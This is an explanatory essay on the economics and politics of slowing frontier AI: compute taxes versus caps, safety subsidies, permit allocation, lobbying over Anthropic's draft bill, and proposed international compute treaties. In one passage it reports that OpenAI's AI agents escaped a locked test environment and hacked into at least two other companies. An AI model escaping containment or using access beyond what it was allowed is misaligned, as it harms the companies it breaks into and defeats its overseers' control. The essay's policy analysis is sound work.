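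Helping the more careful developer also isn't always best. When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the developer that thinks safety is difficult if its rival thinks safety is very easy. If their views are closer, it may be safer to help the rival. Helping the rival can also be safer when one developer is more careful because it expects to lose more in a disaster. A discount for that developer leads its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer's extra spending on safety might not make up for that. A government that gave its favourite laboratory a modest subsidy could therefore increase the risk.

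### Safety spending or more time

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers make all their choices at once, so it can't measure the value of extra time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, the transition takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if they all face the same limit on the share of compute they spend on capabilities research.

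Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety cuts the chance to 53.6 per cent, while the common limit on speed cuts it to 4.1 per cent.

The gap between those two results depends heavily on how Gan assumes safety research progresses. Half of the normal rate of progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises only with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5 to 25 per cent makes safety knowledge grow just 1.6 times as fast, whereas extending the time from 18 months to 69 gives it 3.8 times as long to grow. If progress were proportional to safety compute, the same increase in share would make knowledge grow five times as fast, and mandatory safety spending would look much better.

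Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that the audits can lower the risk but won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines which other use of compute should shrink to make room for safety research. In that paper, moving compute from customers to safety research early in the period lowers a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, or a 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent. Customers lose less if the compute comes from capabilities research instead, provided that research uses more than about 64 per cent of the company's compute. In one frontier developer's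 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come from capabilities research.

Companies might also slow down without being forced to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Both pause when they are level with each other and only slightly past what is safe. If they are far past it, both race, because each further step adds no more danger than the one before and may add less. A regulator that waited until then would face companies with a much stronger incentive to race.

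### Why a short pause may gain nothing

A short pause and a slowly rising cap give researchers different amounts of time in what felipecalerof calls the critical period, just before a dangerous capability emerges, and build up different amounts of overhang (unused improvement in chips and methods).

Suppose that better chips and methods double AI's capability every six months, and that the critical period begins when AI is 8 times as capable as today and ends when it is 16 times as capable. The table compares several policies using these invented numbers.

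| Policy | Critical period begins | Critical period ends | Length | Overhang at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months | None |
| Six-month pause now, no catching up | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 2 times |
| Six-month pause now, caught up by month 24 | Month 19.5 | Month 24 | 4.5 months | None |
| Cap from now that lets capability double yearly | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months | 16 times |
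| The same cap from month 18 | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months | 2 times |

The pause adds no time to the critical period and can shorten it, while the slowly rising cap doubles its length. Starting the cap at month 18 gives the same extra time with a much smaller overhang, but the regulator would have to know when the critical period begins. If it doesn't know, an early start is safer, provided it can enforce the cap against developers who could make a 16-fold jump by breaking it.

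Growing computing power also weakens a limit on the *share* of compute used for research. In Gan's model, halving that share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end point only from 18 to 22.1 months, because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

A fixed tax leaves less overhang than a fixed cap because it lets companies use more compute as compute becomes more valuable. In the graph from the first section, if the value of every unit doubled, the company would go from 40 units to 70 under the $60 million tax. The regulator would have to double the tax to keep the company at 40. Otherwise, a company could pass a dangerous threshold without anyone having decided to allow it.

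A long restriction might reduce the overhang it creates. felipecalerof notes that chips improve partly because manufacturers learn from making them in large numbers. If slower AI progress reduced orders for five years, chips would improve more slowly too. In the example, if potential capability doubled every nine months instead of every six, the early cap would leave an overhang of 2.5 times instead of 16. A six-month pause would be too short to have this effect. A long cap might not have it either, if computing power were so scarce that other customers bought every chip the laboratories no longer wanted. Regulators could also keep the restriction until progress slows for other reasons, such as physical limits on larger training runs.

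### Paying for safety directly

A government could also pay companies to do safety research. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a tax credit modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies had plenty of money but had been spending it elsewhere. Arbel thinks AI developers are similar, and gives the example of OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with 1 or 2 per cent.

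The hardest part of subsidising safety research is again telling it from capabilities research, because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. Arbel replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so they would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy to that work. But a company could claim the credit without diverting anything, by relabelling research it would have done anyway as safety research. If it claimed a 20 per cent credit on $1 billion of research and would have done $900 million of it without the credit, the government would pay $200 million for $100 million of extra research.

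Arbel would also give customers a credit, perhaps 10 per cent of what they spend on tokens from certified systems. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have a reason to seek certification, as foreign manufacturers did when the United States offered tax breaks for efficient appliances. The credit could improve the products companies sell, but a laboratory would lose nothing by using an uncertified model only for its own research.

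Companies may also keep a safety discovery secret to stay ahead of their rivals, although everyone would be safer if they shared it. Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest rates, so that the inventor earns something and other companies can use the method. Volvo gave away its three-point seat belt in 1959, but Ford had found in 1956 that offering seat belts gave it no advantage over Chevrolet.

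felipecalerof suggests a reward that needs no public money, a larger allowance of R&D compute for a company with an approved safety case. In the graph, suppose the company halves the danger of every unit. The best amount of compute rises from 40 units to 60, and a cap raised to that level would be worth $1 billion to the company. Expected harm would still fall slightly, from $1.6 billion to $1.5 billion. The company would therefore have a strong reason to do the research, and the reward would grow as compute became more valuable.

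But if the assessor was wrong and the danger hadn't fallen, the larger allowance would raise expected harm to $3 billion, while a tax credit granted in the same error would lose only money. A regulator could limit the harm by raising the allowance in small steps and reversing the increases if later evidence contradicted the safety case, though companies would then have less reason to invest.

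## Who gains and who loses from a cap?

A cap makes permission to use compute scarce, so a larger allowance can be worth $1 billion to a company. Economists call the income from holding such a right a scarcity rent. Weitzman's formula doesn't account for who receives this rent, but companies and governments care a great deal about it, and their concern affects which rules become law.

### Who gets the $10 billion

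In the example with a cap of 100 units, where the marginal private benefit is 200 − q, permits sell for $100 million each, so together they are worth $10 billion a year. The public receives that money if the government auctions the permits, but existing companies keep it if the government gives the permits away according to past use, which economists call grandfathering.

| Rule | Compute | Companies' gain after payments | Public revenue | Expected harm |
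|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 units | $20 billion | None | $20 billion |
| Cap with free permits | 100 units | $15 billion | None | $8.75 billion |
| Cap with auctioned permits | 100 units | $5 billion | $10 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Tax of $100 million a unit | 100 units | $5 billion | $10 billion | $8.75 billion |

The tax and both kinds of cap prevent the same harm and forgo the same $5 billion in benefits. A government could also tax compute and return the revenue to companies in fixed shares based on past use, which would leave them as well off as free permits do. So the choice between a price and a quantity doesn't determine who gains.

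### Why companies may want a quota

In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that companies prefer quotas to taxes because a quota can have the same effect as a cartel. Competing companies would earn more if they all produced less, but each gains by breaking any agreement to do so. A government quota forces them all to limit production and can keep newcomers out. A tax also reduces output and raises prices, but the government collects the difference between what buyers pay and what companies receive.

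The table above assumes that companies keep all the benefits of compute. Suppose instead that competition has passed the whole $20 billion on to customers. A cap with free permits raises the price customers pay for compute by $100 million a unit, which leaves them with $5 billion. Companies had earned nothing and now earn $10 billion, so they are better off than with no regulation. Under a tax, they would still earn nothing.

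AI developers might gain from a cap even without valuable permits, because much of their research spending goes toward keeping up with one another. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on R&D compute and share a market equally. If a common limit halves their spending and leaves their sales unchanged, each saves $10 billion a year, but their customers get slower progress.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, two rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Either fear of a disaster or a wish to spend less on the race would explain this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its present position.

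### Why legislatures often agree

American legislatures have mostly given companies the kind of regulation that Buchanan and Tullock would predict. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, found that the United States had rarely used taxes or permits to control pollution. When it did, it nearly always chose tradable permits and gave them away according to past pollution. Even the sulphur dioxide programme of 1990 sold less than 3 per cent of its permits at its annual auctions. European governments used environmental taxes much more, but usually set them too low to reduce pollution.

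Keohane and colleagues explain these choices as the result of a political market, in which companies and other groups offer support and legislators supply rules. A small group with a lot at stake has an advantage in this market. In the 1980s, for example, American peanut quotas, import limits and price supports moved $255 million a year from consumers to farmers, costing each consumer $1.23 and bringing each farmer $11,100. Most consumers had no reason to learn about the policy or campaign against it.

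Legislators also tend to set stricter pollution limits for new plants than for old ones, because the owners of existing plants can lobby and companies that don't exist yet can't. This can increase pollution, since companies keep their old plants running for longer. It is less of a worry with AI, because an older model is usually less capable and so less able to cause a catastrophe.

These explanations are plausible, but Keohane and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet verified them empirically. Later schemes have also varied more. The permit scheme for power stations in the north-eastern United States has auctioned most of its permits from the start.

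Europe's carbon market at first gave power companies most of their permits free. The companies raised electricity prices anyway, because using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the permits' market value to customers. From 2013 the European Union made most power companies buy their permits, but industries exposed to foreign competition still received many of theirs free.

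Free allocation can also increase the activity a government wants to limit. Keohane and colleagues warn that companies expecting future permits might pollute more now to qualify for a larger share. In the compute example, companies used 200 units before the cap, so each unit of past use would earn half a permit, worth $50 million a year. A company that expected such a rule would have a strong reason to build up its research compute before the law took effect. Basing the shares on a year that had already ended would prevent this only if companies hadn't guessed the year in advance.

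### Four ways to share out compute

Suppose that five AI companies use 80, 60, 30, 20 and 10 units before a cap of 100 units takes effect. The table shows how four designs would treat the largest and smallest companies. In the last row, any number of companies can hold a licence, but meeting its conditions costs each one $500 million a year.

| Design | Largest company | Smallest company | Who gains most |
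|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits by past compute | Receives 40, worth $4 billion a year | Receives 5, worth $0.5 billion a year | The largest companies |
| Auctioned permits | Pays $100 million a unit | Pays $100 million a unit | The public |
| Equal limit of 20 units per company | Must cut its compute by three-quarters | Can double its compute | Companies behind the leaders |
| Licence with high fixed costs | Pays about $6 million a unit | Pays $50 million a unit | Large companies, if smaller ones leave |

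If permits are tradable and the market works well, the first two designs lead to the same use of compute, because whoever values a permit most ends up with it, whether it comes from the government or from a rival. But under free allocation, a newcomer has to buy permits from established competitors that got theirs for free. An auction treats newcomers and established companies alike, though it still favours those that can raise money easily.

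An equal limit shares a weakness with felipecalerof's company caps: it restrains only the leaders. It also doesn't fix the industry's total. The five companies would use 90 units at first and 100 once the smallest had grown, and each new company could add another 20. A government might still choose an equal limit if it feared one company's dominance more than having several companies close to the frontier.

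Getting a licence uses up a company's money on staff, tests and paperwork, whereas buying a permit transfers the money to someone else. The spending on a licence may be worthwhile if the tests make AI safer, but if they don't, the public gets fewer competitors and no extra safety.

With only a few buyers, one company could also corner the permit market. If a developer bought 20 of the 100 permits and left them unused, the price would rise to $120 million and the unused permits would cost it $2.4 billion. A power company would rarely profit from doing this, but an AI developer might earn more than $2.4 billion by reaching a new capability several months before its rivals. Total compute would fall, which might reduce the danger from compute, but one company would gain far more power over the rest. A regulator could limit how many permits any company may hold. Making companies use their permits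 or lose them would also stop hoarding, but it would push compute back up to the cap.

### The dispute over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

AI companies have both sought and resisted regulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics soon accused the company of writing rules for its own benefit, but disagreed about whether the rules were too broad or too weak.

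David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, objected to the draft's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he said the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he raised the issue again on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. Leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and Sacks argued that companies with more money could absorb the costs more easily. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its leading companies had shaped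 the rules to suit themselves.

The argument that fixed costs burden smaller companies more is sound but limited. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.2 per cent for one earning $5 billion.

Anthropic had answered Sacks's objection before he raised it, in a June framework that said the rules should apply only if a model exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the October draft as a "translation of those ideas into legislative language". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei had made a similar point about the state laws,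 saying Anthropic tried to limit collateral damage by "exempting smaller companies unlikely to produce frontier models from the law". Lawfare, which quotes him, notes that startups don't entirely accept this account.

Anthropic also argues that mandatory rules protect careful companies. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it said that without the law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". More recently, Amodei has written that the company often gave up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission.

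If a final bill keeps the revenue or spending test, few people would call the companies it covers small. Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer, because a fixed threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows. Congress could raise the financial thresholds over time, but raising the compute threshold would be riskier because methods may improve. If they become four times as efficient each year, then in about three years and four months a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP will achieve what a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP does today.

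The FRONTIER Act deals with fixed costs by adding duties as companies grow. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must report on its models and on incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Only the largest developers must hire an outside verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. FAI puts the thresholds for that top tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. These thresholds spare startups the most expensive duty but, like SB 53's revenue test, can miss a well-funded laboratory with no products.

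Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft looked like a victory for the company's business interests over its safety concerns. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

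Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it mustn't be so high that nobody ever does. He said the risk threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

Both complaints could be right, since a law can cover too many companies and require too little of each. A leading company would find such a law convenient. But a legislator who needed votes from both people who feared AI and people who feared regulation might write much the same bill.

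Sacks also favours rules that would suit startups better than large companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Bankruptcy limits a company's losses to what it owns, so liability for a catastrophe would cost a startup's investors far less than a large company's.

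### Exemptions and revenue

Taxes invite lobbying too, usually over exemptions. A company using 100 units in the example pays $10 billion a year in tax. If it persuaded officials to classify a quarter of that compute as tax-free safety research, it would save $2.5 billion a year without changing its work. Few voters would notice the reclassification, whereas a proposal to raise a cap from 100 units to 125 is easy to understand. This fits Weitzman's concern that an agency setting prices might give in to special interests.

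Free permits can attract even more lobbying, because companies are competing for shares of $10 billion a year. Economists call this rent-seeking, and the money companies spend on it produces nothing for anyone else. An auction removes most of the lobbying over shares, though companies would still lobby for a looser cap.

A government that relies on money from AI may also become reluctant to restrict it. In the example, revenue from a tax or an auction is highest at exactly 100 units:

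| Compute allowed or chosen | Tax or permit price | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 150 units | $50 million | $7.5 billion |
| 100 units | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 60 units | $140 million | $8.4 billion |
| 20 units | $180 million | $3.6 billion |
| None | No sales | None |

A government that started with a weak cap would earn more from permits by tightening it, up to a point. But if tests then showed that 60 units was the safe amount, the government would lose $1.6 billion a year by lowering the cap to that level, and it would lose all its permit revenue under a ban. Keohane and colleagues mention that the same incentive can also help, because an agency that earns money from permits has a reason to catch companies that cheat.

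Giving permits away would remove the government's financial interest but strengthen companies' opposition to cuts. A cut from 100 units to 60 would cost companies $4.8 billion a year if their permits were free. Under a tax or an auction, it would cost them $3.2 billion, because their payments to the treasury would fall by $1.6 billion.

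## Is a common tax or a common cap easier for countries to agree on?

A national government can impose a division of permits on its own companies, but an international limit on AI would need terms that the United States and China both accept and keep to, because nobody can impose a division on them. Climate economists have argued for years that countries would find it easier to agree on a price than on a set of quotas, but most international proposals for AI rely on caps.

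### One number instead of many

The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of each participating rich country. Hsu blames this for much of the trouble that followed, because negotiators had to argue over each country's share, and every ton allowed to one had to come from another. Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help*, proposed negotiating a single minimum price on carbon instead, with each country keeping the money it collected.

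Suppose ten identical countries each gain $1 from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and each country cuts one unit for every dollar of tax. A country acting alone would set a tax of $1, because it ignores what the other nine gain. In talks about quotas, it would like the others to cut ten units each while it cuts one, for a net gain of $90.50. If all ten must adopt the same tax, it can't ask the others to cut more than it does. A common tax of p dollars brings it 10p and costs it p²/2, so it would vote for $10, which is also the best rate for the world.

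A higher common price costs each country more, but it also makes all the others cut their emissions, which Weitzman called a "countervailing force" against free-riding. He found that when countries differ, a majority vote weighted by population sets a price close to the best one if the median benefit per person is close to the average. The United States would be very unlikely to let such a vote decide its AI policy, but the incentive doesn't depend on voting.

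Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2015), in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, add that a common price suits an "I will if you will" agreement because every country promises the same thing. A country could meet the promise with a tax, a cap or a hybrid. The three economists and the physicist David MacKay developed the idea in the book *Global Carbon Pricing*, arguing that a well-designed agreement can align countries' self-interest with the public good. Poorer countries would still need help, so Cramton and colleagues propose a green fund, with transfers they expect to be smaller and more predictable than under international permit trading.

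Compute quotas would probably cause the same quarrels over allocation as the Kyoto Protocol. Suppose American companies use 80 units and Chinese companies 20, and the two governments want to halve the total. Cutting both in proportion leaves 40 and 10, which preserves the American lead. Equal shares of 25 would let Chinese companies expand while American companies gave up more than two-thirds of their compute. If American companies then bought 15 units from China at $100 million each, they would pay their main rival $1.5 billion a year. With a common tax, the governments would not have to agree on how to divide a quota, and American companies would not have to buy units from China.

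### A tax that a government can give back

A government that keeps the revenue from a tax can also return it to the company. In the graph from the first section, a tax of $60 million a unit limits the company to 40 units of compute. If the government quietly pays the company $40 million for each unit, the effective tax is $20 million a unit and the company uses 80 units. The government can still prove that it collected the agreed tax.

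Some refunds preserve the incentive a tax creates. Sweden returns the money from its tax on nitrogen oxides to the companies that paid it, in proportion to the energy they produce, so a company that pollutes less for the same energy still comes out ahead. A refund based on compute, however, would cancel a compute tax. So would cheap electricity or a generous defence contract, if the benefit grew with the number of chips in use. Foreign inspectors would have to find all these payments and work out which ones rewarded extra compute.

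Governments have a strong reason to cheat in this way if they regard AI as a source of military or economic power. They are also tempted to cheat on climate treaties, but few governments think that burning more coal will give them a decisive advantage over a rival. The problem is worst in state laboratories, because when one part of a government pays a tax to another, the government as a whole loses no money.

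Without a treaty, countries would choose their own instruments. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman and a co-author, 2019) studies this choice when pollution crosses borders and each country responds strategically to the others. If the countries' uncertainties are independent, each country's best choice still follows the original comparison of slopes, counting only its own costs and benefits.

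A country that counts only its own share of the damage can choose the wrong instrument for the world. Suppose the slope of each country's private benefit, b, is 1, the slope of worldwide damage, d, is 3, and ten countries share the damage equally. Each country counts a damage slope of only 0.3, which is less than 1, so it chooses a tax, although a cap would be better for all ten together. The assumption that the value of compute changes independently in each country also fits AI poorly, because a discovery in one country soon makes compute more valuable in the others.

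### The same limit for every training run

A cap can be a single limit that applies to every country, rather than a total divided among them. If no country may train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, negotiators have to agree on one number, as they would for a tax. Weitzman's objection to quotas is much weaker here, although the limit still restricts the leading country more than one that has never trained a large model.

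A uniform limit also protects better than a common tax when one system could endanger everyone. Suppose ten countries each have a company like the one in the graph, and any model trained with more than 50 units could cause a catastrophe. Under a common tax of $60 million a unit, nine of the companies use 40 units each. In the tenth country, compute is worth $20 million a unit more, so the company there uses 60. The average is only 42 units, but the tenth company has put everyone in danger, even though all ten countries charged the agreed tax.

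Inspectors can check a limit of this kind partly by looking for computing hardware. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make those chips. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices, such as weapons that use AI.

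### What happens when nobody knows the threshold

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment on whether people cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. Players in groups of ten each had €20 at risk and separate money to buy counters. A player's first ten counters cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every counter bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15.

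When players knew that the group needed 150 counters, most groups avoided the loss. If everyone else buys 15, a player who buys only 14 saves €1 but loses €15, so it pays to buy the last counter. In another version, the number needed was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Groups then bought far fewer counters and nearly always lost the money. Players proposed high targets, pledged less than the targets required, and bought less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20 in a further version, made little difference.

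The payoffs explain the collapse. With the wider range, one more counter lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. The 5-cent payment brings the player's return to 20 cents on a €1 counter. The group gets back €2, so it should buy all 200 counters. By the same arithmetic, the last counter is worth €1 to its buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 counters. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in steps and did find a dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large.

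For AI, the uncertainty about where the danger starts is very large. Even if a treaty set an exact compute limit, governments would know that the danger might start well above it, and each would be tempted to go slightly over. However, the players had no way to punish one another. In the version with the wide range, a fine of just over 80 cents for each missing counter would have made buying worthwhile. Inspection and sanctions could likewise make it worthwhile to comply with a compute limit, if governments feared the penalty more than they wanted the extra compute.

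### Five proposed agreements

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presents a full draft treaty written with Akash Wasil. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out hard limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a stricter regime. MIRI has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review earlier proposals and recommend a conditional treaty.

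| Proposal | Limit | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; safeguards required above 10<sup>21</sup> | Countries report where their chips are; outside investigators look for secret sites | Governments halt runs and report suspects to the UN Security Council |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Developers report their compute; chips record their own use | Chips stop working without renewed permission; courts can halt dangerous work |
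| Scher and colleagues | No new training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; approval needed above 10<sup>22</sup>; some research banned | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Plan A | No rapid, automated AI research; limits on new compute | Published research; chips modified so that they can run models but not train them | Each side can destroy the other's new chips |
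| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed ceiling; audits above a compute threshold | Chip sales records, satellites, inspections | The home government pauses an unsafe project |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's limit on total compute is close to what leading models use now, while the MIRI limit is below what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models, but Miotti's draft also bans possessing or using systems above its limit, so companies would have to withdraw their leading products.

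Algorithmic progress would weaken any of these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match today's run of 10<sup>27</sup> in a little over six years. Miotti proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The MIRI researchers would also restrict research into better methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to watch.

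They would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, they would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A hundred hidden groups of that size could do it in 18 days if their owner could make them work together efficiently.

Aguirre would build more of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a certain amount of work until a regulator renewed its licence. He notes that phones already use similar security features, and thinks existing AI chips have what a first version would need. Scher and colleagues are less confident about remote checks. They want inspectors on site at first, since a government that physically controls its chips has time and money to tamper with them.

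Plan A comes closest to a market. As Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes it, governments would limit new compute and robots, auction permits for them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to about 2040. Its most unusual feature is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy the computing power its rival had built since the deal began. This would also deal with the overhang, since neither side could suddenly use ten years of stockpiled chips.

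The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make compute visible and vulnerable but hardly covers how the two governments would decide anything. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that individual members of the project give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

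The conditional treaty requires less of governments. It applies a performance standard across borders, so a developer could train a very large model if its country's AI safety institute found the risk acceptable. But the institutes would need to trust one another's results, and a government that wanted its own company to win could pressure its institute. Foreign inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can tell whether a safety judgement was honest.

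An agreement also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties and groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends that an AI agreement last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when countries could safely relax the limit. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

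### The politics in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or choose between a tax and a cap. They said that both companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

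A security failure had made the subject more urgent. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training, and Sam Altman later said the world might have to pace AI development.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are an international quantity instrument, but the United States imposed them without China's agreement. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so restricting where chips are shipped doesn't determine who uses them.

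China also has far less computing power for AI than the United States, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to reject quotas based on present use. A limit on the size of each training run would suit them better, since it would stop American companies first. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead.

Countries could offer to relax export controls in return for cooperation on AI regulation. Belfield suggests that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. China would then get chips by accepting inspection, instead of being denied them whatever it did. The offer would appeal less to China if it learned to do without foreign chips, and the Chinese company Huawei already makes AI chips.

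### Countries that don't join

When a restriction in one place moves an activity elsewhere, economists call it leakage. A tax can give companies more reason to leave than a cap with free permits does. In the graph, the company earns $5 billion without regulation, $3.2 billion under a cap of 40 units, and $0.8 billion under the equivalent tax. Moving to an unregulated country would therefore gain it $1.8 billion under the cap and $4.2 billion under the tax. Auctioned permits create the same incentive to leave as the tax.

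Leakage can occur even if no company moves, because when members of an agreement buy fewer chips, chips become cheaper for everyone else. A carbon tariff on imports partly addresses the equivalent problem in climate policy, and Scholefield and colleagues discuss a similar plan in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. But trade restrictions would not apply to a laboratory's best model if the laboratory used it only for its own research.

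Leakage can also be smaller for AI than for carbon. Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use methods discovered in the United States, so an American halt would slow them too. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Neither a tax nor a cap can gain much more time than that unless it also reaches countries outside the agreement.

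Countries could apply a cap or a tax at chip factories to reach buyers in every country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas and a global chip registry among the tools for enforcing a pause. A tax at the factory would raise chip prices everywhere, but a hospital would pay the same tax on a chip as a frontier laboratory. The revenue would also go to the few countries that make chips, so the others would lose the main attraction of a common carbon price, which is that each country keeps the revenue it collects.

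Controls on new chips don't cover chips already sold. Those will soon be a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue that the share doesn't matter, because a country outside the agreement needs only enough chips for one dangerous run. At the speed assumed above, about 80,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year. If methods improve threefold annually, fewer than 3,000 could do the same three years from now.
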